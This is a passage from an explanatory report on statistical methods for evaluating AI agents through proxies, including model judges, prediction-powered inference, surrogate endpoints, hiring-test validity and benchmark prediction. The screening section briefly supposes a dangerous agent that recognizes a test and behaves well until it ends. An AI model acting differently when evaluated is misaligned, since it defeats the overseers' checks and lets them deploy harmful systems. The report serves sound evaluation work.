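and the total cost is $C = c_H n + c_J N$. Murakami (1950), in *Some considerations on the ratio and regression estimates*, compared such methods at equal cost and gave the lowest variance that a fixed budget can buy. Here it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{C}\left(\sqrt{c_H(1-\rho^2)} + \rho\sqrt{c_J}\right)^2.$$

If the firm spends the whole budget on human grades, the variance is $\sigma^2 c_H/C$. The mixture is therefore better only if

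$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\sqrt{\frac{c_J}{c_H}} < 1,$$

which rearranges to

$$\frac{c_H}{c_J} > \frac{\left(1+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\right)^2}{\rho^2}.$$

The table gives this break-even cost ratio for several correlations. The last column shows how much of the original budget the best mixture needs to match the precision of human grades alone, if a human grade costs 100 times as much as a judge's grade.

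| ρ | Value of one human grade with unlimited free judging | Break-even cost ratio | Budget needed at a cost ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 42 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 14 | 84% |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 6 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2.5 | 28% |

For example, suppose a human grade costs $5 and a judge's grade costs 5 cents. With $1,000, the firm can buy 200 human grades. If ρ is 0.7, it does better to buy about 180 human grades and 1,800 judge grades, which together are as precise as 325 human grades. If ρ is 0.3, the best mixture is only as precise as 207 human grades, a gain that hardly justifies setting up a judge.

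Adding a cheap measure can also waste money. *Guidelines for Using Double Sampling in Avian Population Monitoring* (Collins, 2007) describes a survey of American black ducks in which crews counted birds along 100 stretches of 29 km, both from a fast aeroplane and from a slower helicopter that missed fewer birds. A stretch cost $61 by aeroplane and $1,135 by helicopter, about 19 times as much. But the correlation between the two counts was only 0.16, so combining them would save money only if the helicopter cost more than about 154 times as much as the aeroplane. At the actual cost ratio of 19, the correlation would have to be above 0.44. In Collins's calculations, using helicopters alone was slightly more precise than using both at every budget from $20,000 to $100,000.

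### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced *prediction-powered inference*, which applies the same idea to predictions from machine-learning models. In its simplest form, one averages the judge's grades over a large sample and then corrects that average by the judge's error on a small sample that people have also graded:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average (large sample)} + \text{average of human minus judge (small sample)}.$$

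Suppose the judge passes 85% of 10,000 replies. On a random 200 that people also grade, the judge passes 84% and the people pass 78%. The judge's pass rate is 6 points too high on that sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 replies is 79%.

The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the second term measures the judge's bias and removes it. Dell and Rambachan trace the formula to older work on missing data. Here, the missing data are the human grades that nobody collected. A bad judge still makes the estimate less precise, and this simple form can be less precise than the 200 human grades alone. If human and judge grades vary equally, this happens whenever ρ is below 0.5. A refined version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight that shrinks as ρ falls. With the best weight and unlimited judge grades, its variance is $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)/n$, as in the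 formula above.

The method needs human grades for a random sample of the replies the firm cares about. If people only grade replies that contain the word "refund", for example, the correction shows how the judge errs on those replies and may be wrong for others. Human grades of last year's agent have the same weakness, because the judge may make different mistakes on the new agent's replies. Dell and Rambachan allow some replies to have a higher chance of being picked than others, as long as every reply has some chance and the analysis weights the grades accordingly.

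Human grades are still needed even with several judges. If three judges made independent mistakes, one could work out their error rates from how often they disagree alone. But Dell and Rambachan cite evidence that frontier models tend to make mistakes on the same items, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Three judges may therefore agree because they all made the same mistake.

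### Why a model judge can at most halve the human labels

A model judge is most attractive when a new system may be better than every existing one, because people then find its work slow and difficult to grade. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that the savings in this case are small: if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

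The proof concerns pass-or-fail grades. Let $b$ be the share of the model's outputs that truly pass, and let $a$ be the share of outputs on which the judge's grade matches the truth. The theorem assumes that

$$0.5 \le a \le b,$$

and concludes that $\rho^2 \le 0.5$. The effective sample size is then at most $n/(1-0.5) = 2n$, so even unlimited free grades from the judge are worth no more than a second set of human labels. The theorem further assumes that human labels come from a simple random sample, that the estimate must be unbiased, and that the method doesn't try to model which prompts the judge finds hard.

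High agreement isn't enough. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and the judge grades 900 of the 1,000 correctly. The judge is most useful if it fails all 100 wrong answers and wrongly fails 100 good ones. Even then, half of the answers it fails are good, $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8. If the judge misses 50 wrong answers and fails 50 good ones, its agreement rate is still 90%, but each human label is worth only about 1.25.

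A judge can have high agreement with the truth and still be useless. If the true pass rate is 90%, a judge that fails a random 10% of answers would match the truth 82% of the time and report the correct pass rate. But its grades would have no correlation with the truth, so no correction method could extract useful information from them.

Using the judge's grades without correction can be worse still, because Dorner and colleagues show that it can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the firm uses its answers as the key. Model A gets those 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. Model A also matches the judge's wrong answer on 15 questions and model B on only 5, so A scores 95 and B scores 85. The better model scores lower because it shares fewer of the judge's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues found a milder form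 of this in practice. The ranking of the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed considerably when Llama 3 70B provided the answer key.

In practice, the savings are usually smaller than the theorem allows. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible value of a human label from real grades on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. It stayed below two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below two. In earlier studies they review, prediction-powered inference rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50%. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped somewhat, but the value still stayed below two for models about as good as the judge. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem also applies to later models if its assumptions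 hold.

A judge can save more if grading a task is easier than doing it. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises to $2/\varepsilon$. With half as many mistakes, each human label could be worth up to four without the judge. A judge that can run a program to see whether it works may well make fewer mistakes than the model. One that must decide whether a legal argument is sound probably won't, unless it is better at legal reasoning than the model.

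### Ways to get more from an imperfect judge

One way around the limit is to choose which replies people grade. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) send a reply to the expensive grader more often when the cheap one is likely to be wrong. The ideal probability of sending a reply is proportional to the typical size of the cheap grader's error on replies of that kind, up to a maximum of 1. To keep the estimate unbiased, they weight the difference between a reply's two grades by the inverse of that probability. If a reply had a one-in-ten chance of an expensive grade, the difference counts ten times.

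Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. Their method needed only about 40% of the budget that expensive grades alone would have required for the same precision. But this is weak evidence about savings on human labels, because no human graded anything in this test. The expensive grade was the majority vote of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one came from a small model they had trained to predict that vote. On a task with human grades, using an AI judge's uncertainty to choose which replies humans would grade was only slightly better than choosing them at random, partly because the judge's uncertainty estimates didn't vary much.

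Their rule for when to use the cheap grader compares the mixture with buying both grades for every reply, so it sometimes recommends a mixture when buying only the expensive grades would be cheaper. The break-even ratio above compares the mixture with buying only the expensive grades.

Another approach is to model the judge's mistakes directly. Suppose a judge flags 12% of an agent's replies as failures. If it catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good replies, the true failure rate is

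$$\frac{0.12 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} \approx 8.2\%.$$

This calculation is unreliable when failures are rare. If the judge flags 8% of good replies rather than 5%, the true failure rate is only 4.9%. The firm must estimate the judge's error rates from a small set of human labels, so it could easily confuse 5% with 8%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to make such estimates more stable. They use the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then find the failure rate, and the error rates within those ranges, that best fit all the data. The ranges narrow as human labels accumulate. The estimate is biased if a range excludes the true error rate, but Shen and colleagues accept some bias to reduce noise. Dorner and colleagues' theorem covers only unbiased estimates, so it doesn't limit this method.

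The gains so far are moderate. Shen and colleagues report up to about 9% lower mean squared error than comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when they estimate the judge's errors separately at different levels of its confidence. The gains are largest when human labels are scarce. A 30% reduction is about what 43% more human labels would achieve, which is useful, but human labels are still needed.

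### Pass-or-fail decisions about rare dangers

In a safety decision, whether a dangerous system gets through usually matters more than the average quality of the group. Suppose an online marketplace can choose between two tests to screen 1,010 support agents before listing them, and 10 of those agents would leak customer data.

| | Sensitive test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous agents it catches | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
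| Safe agents it wrongly fails | 50 of 1,000 | 5 of 1,000 |
| ρ between result and danger | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Total cost if a missed leak costs $1,000,000 | $1.5 million | $5.05 million |
| Total cost if a missed leak costs $50,000 | $550,000 | $300,000 |

The costs assume that the marketplace loses $10,000 whenever it wrongly rejects a safe agent. The strict test has the higher correlation, but it lets through five dangerous agents instead of one. If a leak costs $1 million, the sensitive test costs less than a third as much overall. If a leak costs $50,000, the strict test is cheaper. The sensitive test becomes the cheaper choice when a missed leak costs more than about 11 times as much as a wrong rejection, and the marketplace can't tell from ρ whether its own costs are above that threshold.

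Because the base rate is low, only 9 of the 59 agents that fail the sensitive test are dangerous, or 15%. A failure is therefore a good reason to investigate but weak evidence that the agent leaks data. Of the 951 that pass, one is dangerous, which is about a tenth of the original rate but may still be too high if a single leak would be catastrophic. These figures assume that no dangerous agent recognizes the test and behaves well until it ends.

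### Why correlation is not enough

These calculations all take the correlation between proxy and target as given. But people often use a proxy to judge a change, such as a new drug or a new way of training an agent, and the change can alter how the proxy relates to the target. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because they often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure in place of strokes, to avoid waiting for patients to die or recover.

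In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do to replace the real outcome in a trial. The treatment must affect the surrogate, the treatment must affect the outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. Correlation speaks only to the last of these. Prentice also required the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. In symbols, with treatment $Z$, surrogate $S$ and outcome $T$,

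$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

Once one knows a patient's surrogate value, learning whether she received the treatment must not change the prediction of her outcome.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, showed how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing they would also save lives. CAST first gave patients the drugs, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats were suppressed to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo. The treatment had therefore worked, as measured by the surrogate, for every patient in the comparison.

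The trial's monitors stopped both drugs early, in 1989. In the final results, which Debra Echt and colleagues published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug (8.3%) had died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths and cardiac arrests from abnormal heart rhythms, but there were 43 of these with the drugs and 16 with the placebo. The drugs could probably trigger fatal rhythms themselves, which a count of extra beats did not reveal.

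This is an example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. A harmful side effect can cause this. Confounding can also contribute: if heart damage causes both extra beats and death, suppressing the beats leaves the damage untreated.

The paradox can arise even without side effects or confounding. Suppose the support firm has 100 customers. Thirty get fast replies and would not renew without them. The other 70 get slow replies, and reply speed doesn't affect whether they renew. An update to the agent speeds up replies to the 70 but slows down replies to the 30. The number of customers with fast replies rises from 30 to 70, and fast replies never discourage anyone from renewing, but the firm loses 30 renewals.

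For an AI system, the change is often a new training method. Suppose test scores correlated at 0.9 with renewals across last year's agents. A vendor then trains its agent specifically to raise the score, which is the situation Goodhart's law describes. The firm could apply Prentice's last condition by comparing agents with equal scores, trained with and without the new method. If those trained with it keep fewer customers, the score doesn't capture the method's full effect on renewals. This check requires renewal figures for both groups, so the firm has to measure renewals directly at least once after the training method changes.

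## How well credentials and tests predict performance at work

The support firm's gain from its one-hour test depends on ρ, which it can barely estimate from last year's six agents. Employers have much better estimates for people, because psychologists have compared applicants' test scores with their later work since the early twentieth century. These estimates give some idea of how high a correlation a sensible test can reach, although psychologists have sometimes relied for decades on figures that turned out to be too high.

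### Validity of common hiring methods

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarized 85 years of research on 19 hiring methods, using meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Most of these studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings.

Researchers had to pool studies because a typical one covered only 40 to 70 employees. A study of 50 employees that finds a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.53. Schmidt and Hunter attribute most of the variation in results between studies of the same test to small samples and measurement error, whereas psychologists had long attributed it to subtle differences between jobs.

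*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) revised most of the figures downwards. The table compares the old and new figures. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed rule. In a work sample, the applicant does part of the job, such as repairing a motor. The last column shows the level that a method's true validity should exceed in about 90% of workplaces.

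| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Level exceeded in 90% of workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
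| Years of education | 0.10 | Not re-estimated | |

Under the same bell-curve assumption as for the ten agents, a measure with a validity of 0.42 ranks two random applicants in the right order 64% of the time. The figure falls to 60% at a validity of 0.31 and to 53% at 0.10.

Schmidt and Hunter note that the figure for education applies to applicants for the same job, who have often had similar schooling. In the general population, education and cognitive ability correlate at about 0.55. So an employer may learn quite a lot from a random adult's degree, even if degrees help very little in choosing which of ten applicants to hire.

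In the revised figures, the methods most closely tied to a particular job predict performance best. Structured interviews, job knowledge tests and work samples all rank above general cognitive tests, although job knowledge tests and work samples are only usable with applicants who already know the work.

A weaker test can still be the better addition to an existing one. In Schmidt and Hunter's figures, a work sample has a higher validity than an integrity test, but it also correlates at 0.38 with cognitive ability, while integrity tests don't correlate with it at all. Adding a work sample to a cognitive test raises the combined validity from 0.51 to 0.63. Adding an integrity test raises it to

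$$\sqrt{0.51^2 + 0.41^2} \approx 0.65.$$

### When employers see only the people they hired

An employer can compare test scores with performance only for the applicants it took on. Suppose a test correlates at 0.5 with performance across all applicants, and the employer hires those with scores in the top half. Their scores are bunched together, with a standard deviation only 0.6 times that of all applicants, and the correlation among them is only about 0.33. This is called *range restriction*. Let $r$ be the correlation among the hired, and let $U$ be the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the hired. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among all applicants is

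$$\rho = \frac{U r}{\sqrt{1 + (U^2 - 1)\,r^2}}.$$

Here $U$ is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the formula turns 0.33 back into 0.5.

Psychologists accept the formula but disagree about which value of $U$ to use. Most studies don't report how spread out the applicants' scores were, so earlier researchers estimated $U$ from the few that did and applied it to all of them. Sackett and colleagues object that those few studies were unusual. In roughly 80% of studies of cognitive tests, researchers tested people who already had the job. The employer had chosen these people in some other way, such as by interview, so their test scores were nearly as spread out as those of applicants. If interview ratings correlate at 0.5 with test scores and the employer hires the 30% who interview best, the standard deviation of the test scores falls only to 0.9 times that of the applicants.

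College admissions show how much a careless correction can exaggerate. Across 174 American colleges, the average offer rate was 62%, which would imply a $U$ of 1.54 if the colleges had admitted students on SAT scores alone. The actual $U$ was 1.2 because they also used other information.

For cognitive tests, Schmidt and Hunter's figure began as a raw correlation of 0.28. Correcting for noise in supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction with a $U$ of 1.5 raised it to 0.51. A later set of 264 similar studies had a $U$ of 1.06, which would raise 0.36 to only about 0.38. Sackett and colleagues reached 0.31 by making no correction for range restriction, adding studies with lower raw correlations and including jobs at every level of complexity.

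Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the advice not to correct studies of current employees for range restriction. Making no correction means assuming there was no restriction, which is rarely quite true. Other critics object to pooling simple and complex jobs. Schmidt and Hunter report validities for cognitive tests ranging from 0.23 in unskilled jobs to 0.58 in professional and managerial ones, so an average may be a poor guide to either.

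Sackett and colleagues accept that 0.31 is a cautious estimate, but they calculate that it can't be much too low. If every employer had hired only the top 5% of applicants, using a method that correlated at 0.5 with the test, the corrected figure would be 0.34. For it to reach 0.50, employers would have had to hire only the top 1%, using a method that correlated at 0.9 with the test. It is hard to believe that hundreds of ordinary employers did this, so 0.31 is probably closer to the truth than 0.50 for the average job. For a complex job, the validity may well be higher than 0.31.

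### Integrity tests

Employers use integrity tests to avoid hiring people who will steal, drink at work, fight or sabotage equipment. The tests are questionnaires, some with direct questions about attitudes to theft or past dishonesty. They are the closest human equivalent to testing whether an AI system is trustworthy, but the evidence on them is much less clear than the evidence on skill tests.

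*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) estimated that integrity tests correlate at 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, based on 23 studies that tested job applicants and later assessed their work. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) applied stricter rules for including studies and estimated 0.18 from 24 studies of the same kind. Each estimate is based on about 7,000 people.

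Validity estimates may depend on who did the research. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found an average validity for job performance of 0.27 in studies by the tests' publishers and 0.12 in studies by others. Publishers have a reason to prefer good results, though their studies may also differ in other ways. Ones and colleagues used many unpublished studies and data sets from publishers, which independent reviewers cannot check. According to Sackett and colleagues, an attempt to reconcile the two meta-analyses failed. The 0.31 in the table is an average of 0.18 and a recalculated 0.44 for the older studies, so if either meta-analysis is right, the 0.31 is wrong.

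All of these figures concern overall job performance. Integrity tests are supposed to predict misconduct, and how well they appear to do so depends heavily on how researchers measure misconduct. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.11 when other people reported it, and 0.15 when researchers used employers' records.

The self-reports may make the tests look better than they are. Someone who admits to a tolerant view of theft on the test will probably also admit to stealing in a survey, while a careful thief will admit to neither. The two questionnaires would then agree partly because both measure candour. In *Validity of Integrity Tests for Predicting Drug and Alcohol Abuse*, Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones similarly found correlations of 0.34 to 0.51 between integrity test scores and students' and employees' own admissions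 of abuse.

But records can understate how well a test predicts misconduct, because employers don't catch most of it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 employees steal. A test flags 120 of them, along with 120 of the 800 who don't steal, so it correlates at 0.42 with theft. If the employer catches one thief in ten, at random, and the test flagged 12 of those 20, its correlation with recorded theft is only 0.12. Undetected theft could therefore explain the whole gap between a test's correlations with self-reports and with records, even if every self-report were honest.

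We can't tell from the published correlations how much each explanation contributes. Ones and colleagues found that, when self-reports were excluded, the tests predicted theft less well than disruptive behaviour in general. This may be because theft is especially hard to detect, or because it is harder to predict. Employers would learn more from studying a few workplaces where they could detect nearly all theft than from another large survey.

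### How quickly employers stop relying on credentials

A credential matters most before the employer has seen any work. In 2001, the economists Joseph Altonji and Charles Pierret tested this with an American survey that followed young people into their careers and included a cognitive test whose results employers generally could not see. Over time, wages became more closely linked to the hidden test scores and less closely linked to schooling. This is what we would expect if employers base wages on schooling at first and then learn who is good at the job.

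In 2007, Fabian Lange used the same kind of evidence to estimate how fast employers learn. He found that their initial errors about a worker's productivity shrink by half within about three years. In the standard model of such learning, each year of work provides one more equally noisy observation, and the weight that remains on the employer's first impression after $t$ years is

$$\frac{1}{1 + t/3}.$$

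This is 75% after one year, 50% after three and 25% after nine. So the employer's information at hiring is about as informative as three years of observed work. Lange inferred this from wages, so the estimate assumes that pay keeps up with what employers believe.

The faster employers learn how productive a worker is, the less that worker can gain from a credential that only signals ability. Lange estimated that signalling accounts for less than a quarter of the financial return to schooling.

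### Students on either side of a diploma threshold

People with diplomas earn more than people without them, but they may also be more able. In 2014, Damon Clark and Paco Martorell separated the effect of the diploma from the effect of ability by studying American students who had to pass an exam to graduate from high school. They compared students who barely passed their last attempt before the end of school with students who barely failed it. The two groups had nearly the same skills and the same years of schooling, but those who passed were much more likely to get the diploma.

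If employers paid for the diploma itself, as they do in Spence's model, earnings should jump at the pass mark. Clark and Martorell found little evidence of a jump. Perhaps employers rarely check for a diploma in the jobs these students get, or can already judge applicants from other information. The result suggests that the diploma itself adds little for students near the pass mark. Graduates as a group may still be better workers, so the result doesn't show that a diploma is a bad predictor of performance.

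### Managers who overrule a test

Employers who test applicants must also decide how much to trust their own judgement. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs (*Discretion in Hiring*, 2018). The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore it. Workers stayed about 15% longer after the firms began testing.

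Hoffman and colleagues found that when managers overruled the test more often, by hiring yellow applicants while green ones were available, their hires left sooner, even when the applicants were similar. If managers usually had good reasons to overrule the test, such as something they noticed in an interview, these hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. Managers sometimes later hired green applicants they had passed over, and these workers tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them.

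Length of stay is itself only a proxy for good work. It matters a lot in jobs with high turnover, but a manager might reasonably accept a shorter stay from a much more productive worker. Hoffman and colleagues looked for this trade-off in the firms that had productivity data and didn't find it.

### Cover letters before and after language models

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happens when a signal suddenly becomes easy to produce. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them, from January 2021 to July 2024. Galdin and Silbert compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

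They used a language model to score how relevant each proposal was to the job and how closely the worker had tailored it. A proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. They measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT was released.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. The score was useful to employers because workers who put in more effort wrote higher-scoring proposals and were more likely to complete the job. After ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay much less for a high score, and the score no longer predicted whether the hired worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, higher scores went with less effort. The average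 number of proposals per job also rose from 29 to 63.

To estimate how this affects who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT. In the model, more able workers find it easier to write a good proposal, and proposal scores have a correlation of 0.55 with ability. They then simulated the same market without written proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to need higher pay, which put them at a disadvantage when employers had to choose mainly on price. Average wages fell by 5%, but employers were no worse off, because the lower wages made up for the drop in ability.

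These effects are simulated, and the real ones may be smaller because the simulation makes proposals completely useless. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that proposals kept about half their value after an AI writing tool was introduced on the same website, with the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks falling by 52%. Employers began to rely more on workers' past jobs, which may not have helped much, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics, such as a worker's reputation on the website, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability.

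Better writing doesn't always fool employers. *Labor market signals* (2026) describes two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but applicants didn't get more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little attention.

### Applying the hiring evidence to AI agents

The exact validities from these studies of people don't carry over to AI agents, because agents vary in different ways than job applicants do. But it seems reasonable to infer that a test made of real support tickets would predict how well an agent does support work better than a general quiz would.

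Range restriction applies to agents too. If the support firm deploys only agents with high test scores, its records will make the test look less useful than it is. An employer would have to hire rejected applicants to find out how they would have done, but the firm could more easily test rejected agents by giving each one 1% of its tickets, as long as the agent is safe enough to try.

A track record is harder to build up when a vendor replaces its agent every year. If the firm learned about agents as slowly as Lange's employers learned about workers, it would still put 75% of the weight on its first impression when the replacement arrived. But an agent can handle thousands of tickets in its first week, so the firm may learn very quickly how well it resolves them, though it would still have to wait six months for renewals.

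Retesting copies of an agent removes luck from the score. Suppose two runs of a test correlate at 0.7 and a single run has a validity of 0.42. Unlimited retesting would raise the validity to $0.42/\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 0.50, but no higher, because the remaining error comes from differences between the test and the job.

A bad choice does more harm when the chosen worker is copied. An employer who fills 100 jobs, each with the best of ten applicants on a test with a validity of 0.42, will almost certainly end up with an above-average workforce, because hires who do better than their scores predicted offset those who do worse. If a firm uses the same test to choose one AI agent out of ten and runs 100 copies of it, there is about a one-in-four chance that all 100 will be below average.

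For trustworthiness, the evidence on integrity tests suggests that a firm should not check a questionnaire about an agent's values against the agent's own account of its behaviour. Instead, the firm can record every action the agent takes, which no employer can do with a person, and have people audit a random sample. The audits would have to catch most misconduct, or the firm would have the same problem as an employer who catches one thief in ten.

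## What correlations among AI benchmarks show

AI benchmarks often correlate with each other at 0.8 or more, but these correlations are between one test and another. In Sackett and colleagues' revised figures, even the best hiring method correlates at only 0.42 with performance at work. Correlations between benchmarks can help the support firm decide whether a cheap benchmark can replace an expensive one, but not whether either predicts renewals.

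### How PACE selects 100 cheap items

Song and colleagues developed PACE, which predicts a model's score on an expensive agent benchmark from its results on 100 cheap test items. The calibration set contains 14 models' results on 44,238 items from 19 cheap benchmarks and their scores on four agent benchmarks. Three of the four are about software: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (where many issues include screenshots) and SWT-bench (where the agent writes tests that expose a bug). The fourth, GAIA, consists of questions that require web browsing and other tools.

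For each agent benchmark, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set one model aside and use only the other 13.
2. For each cheap item, calculate the rank correlation across the 13 models between the result on that item and the agent score. Ignore the sign, so that an item that good agents tend to fail counts as much as one they tend to pass.
3. Calculate each item's *leverage*, which is how much it contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of results.
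4. Pick some of the 100 items by their correlation alone and the others by correlation multiplied by leverage.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the 13 agent scores from the results on these items.
6. Apply the formula to the model that was set aside, and compare the prediction with its actual score.

Song and colleagues repeat this, setting aside each of the 14 models in turn. They also fit the formula to many resampled versions of the agent scores, because a score from a few hundred tasks is uncertain. This raises the average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.66 to 0.81.

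Setting a model aside is essential when there are far more items than models. Song and colleagues also tried lasso regression, a standard method that selects items and fits their weights together. Its predictions had an average rank correlation with the actual scores of 0.99 on the models used for fitting, but 0.46 on models set aside.

| Agent benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
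|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

### Why visual puzzles predict a coding score

Lasso predictions for SWE-bench Verified had the smallest average error in the table, 2.8 points, but also the lowest rank correlation with the actual scores, 0.15. This is probably because the 14 models had similar scores on the benchmark. When scores are this close together, even a poor prediction has a small error, and ranking the models is hard.

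The ranking on SWE-bench Verified is also uncertain. Because the benchmark samples 500 issues, the score of a model that solves about 70% of such issues has a standard error of about 2 points, although comparing models on the same issues removes some of this noise. No proxy could reliably predict an order that might change with a different set of issues. With 14 models, a rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.67 runs from 0.2 to 0.9, so PACE may predict this benchmark as well as it predicts the others.

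PACE selected a strange set of items for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark consists of text and code, but 63 of the 100 selected items come from VisualPuzzles and VisualWebBench, which test models on pictures and screenshots of web pages. Only 7 items involve writing code. For SWE-bench Multimodal, which does include images, PACE selected only 25 visual items.

Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models can already solve the coding items, so those items don't help tell the models apart, while the visual items do. This is plausible, but luck probably contributes too. If 6 of 13 models solved an item that had nothing to do with skill as an agent, there would be a 1 in 858 chance that the solvers were exactly the six best or the six worst agents. Among 44,238 such items, about 52 would separate the agents perfectly by luck.

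Items chosen by luck wouldn't help predict the scores of a model that was set aside, so PACE's selections must also reflect some real signal. But the visual items are weak evidence about which skills coding agents need. They will probably also stop predicting coding performance if a developer improves its model's vision without improving its coding.

### What PACE costs

Song and colleagues list what each item costs to run with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cost $595 at $1.19 each, while the 100 items that PACE chose for it cost about $1 to $2 in total. The paper's claim of a roughly hundredfold saving compares PACE with a random sample of agent tasks that predicts the full score equally well and costs less than the full benchmark.

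The calibration set is an upfront expense of about $30,000 if all 14 models cost as much to run as Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the listed prices and item counts, running all 19 cheap benchmarks costs about $890 per model, though Song and colleagues may have paid less because their table has about a quarter fewer items than the listed total. The four agent benchmarks cost another $1,270 per model.

PACE then saves about $1,270 on each new model, so it pays for itself after about 24 models. If the 14 models' agent scores are already public, the calibration set costs about $12,500, and PACE pays for itself after about 10 models.

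A developer that tests hundreds of versions of a model during training would recover this cost quickly. A firm that wants to compare ten models once could run all four agent benchmarks on them for about $12,700. Building its own calibration set would make sense only if it expected to test many more models. It could save money by using a calibration set that someone else has paid for, but Song and colleagues recommend refreshing the set periodically as models change, so the cost recurs.

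The items are so cheap that using fewer would save almost nothing more, but very few are needed. The average error is 4.0 points with 25 items, compared with 3.4 points with 500.

### The common factor behind benchmark scores

Visual puzzles can help to predict coding scores because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, so 77% of the table is empty. The scores that exist fit a simple pattern:

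$$x_{mb} \approx \mu_b + a_b\,g_m + c_b\,h_m.$$

Here $x_{mb}$ is the rescaled score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, and $\mu_b$ is the average score on that benchmark. The number $g_m$ measures the model's general capability, and $a_b$ measures how strongly the benchmark score depends on it. The number $h_m$ describes which kinds of task the model is relatively good at, and $c_b$ describes which kinds the benchmark favours.

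When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the scores and predicted them, the error was smallest with two factors. In the published scores alone, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlate positively with the first, common factor. The second factor has long-context and coding benchmarks at one end, and competition mathematics and web search by agents at the other.

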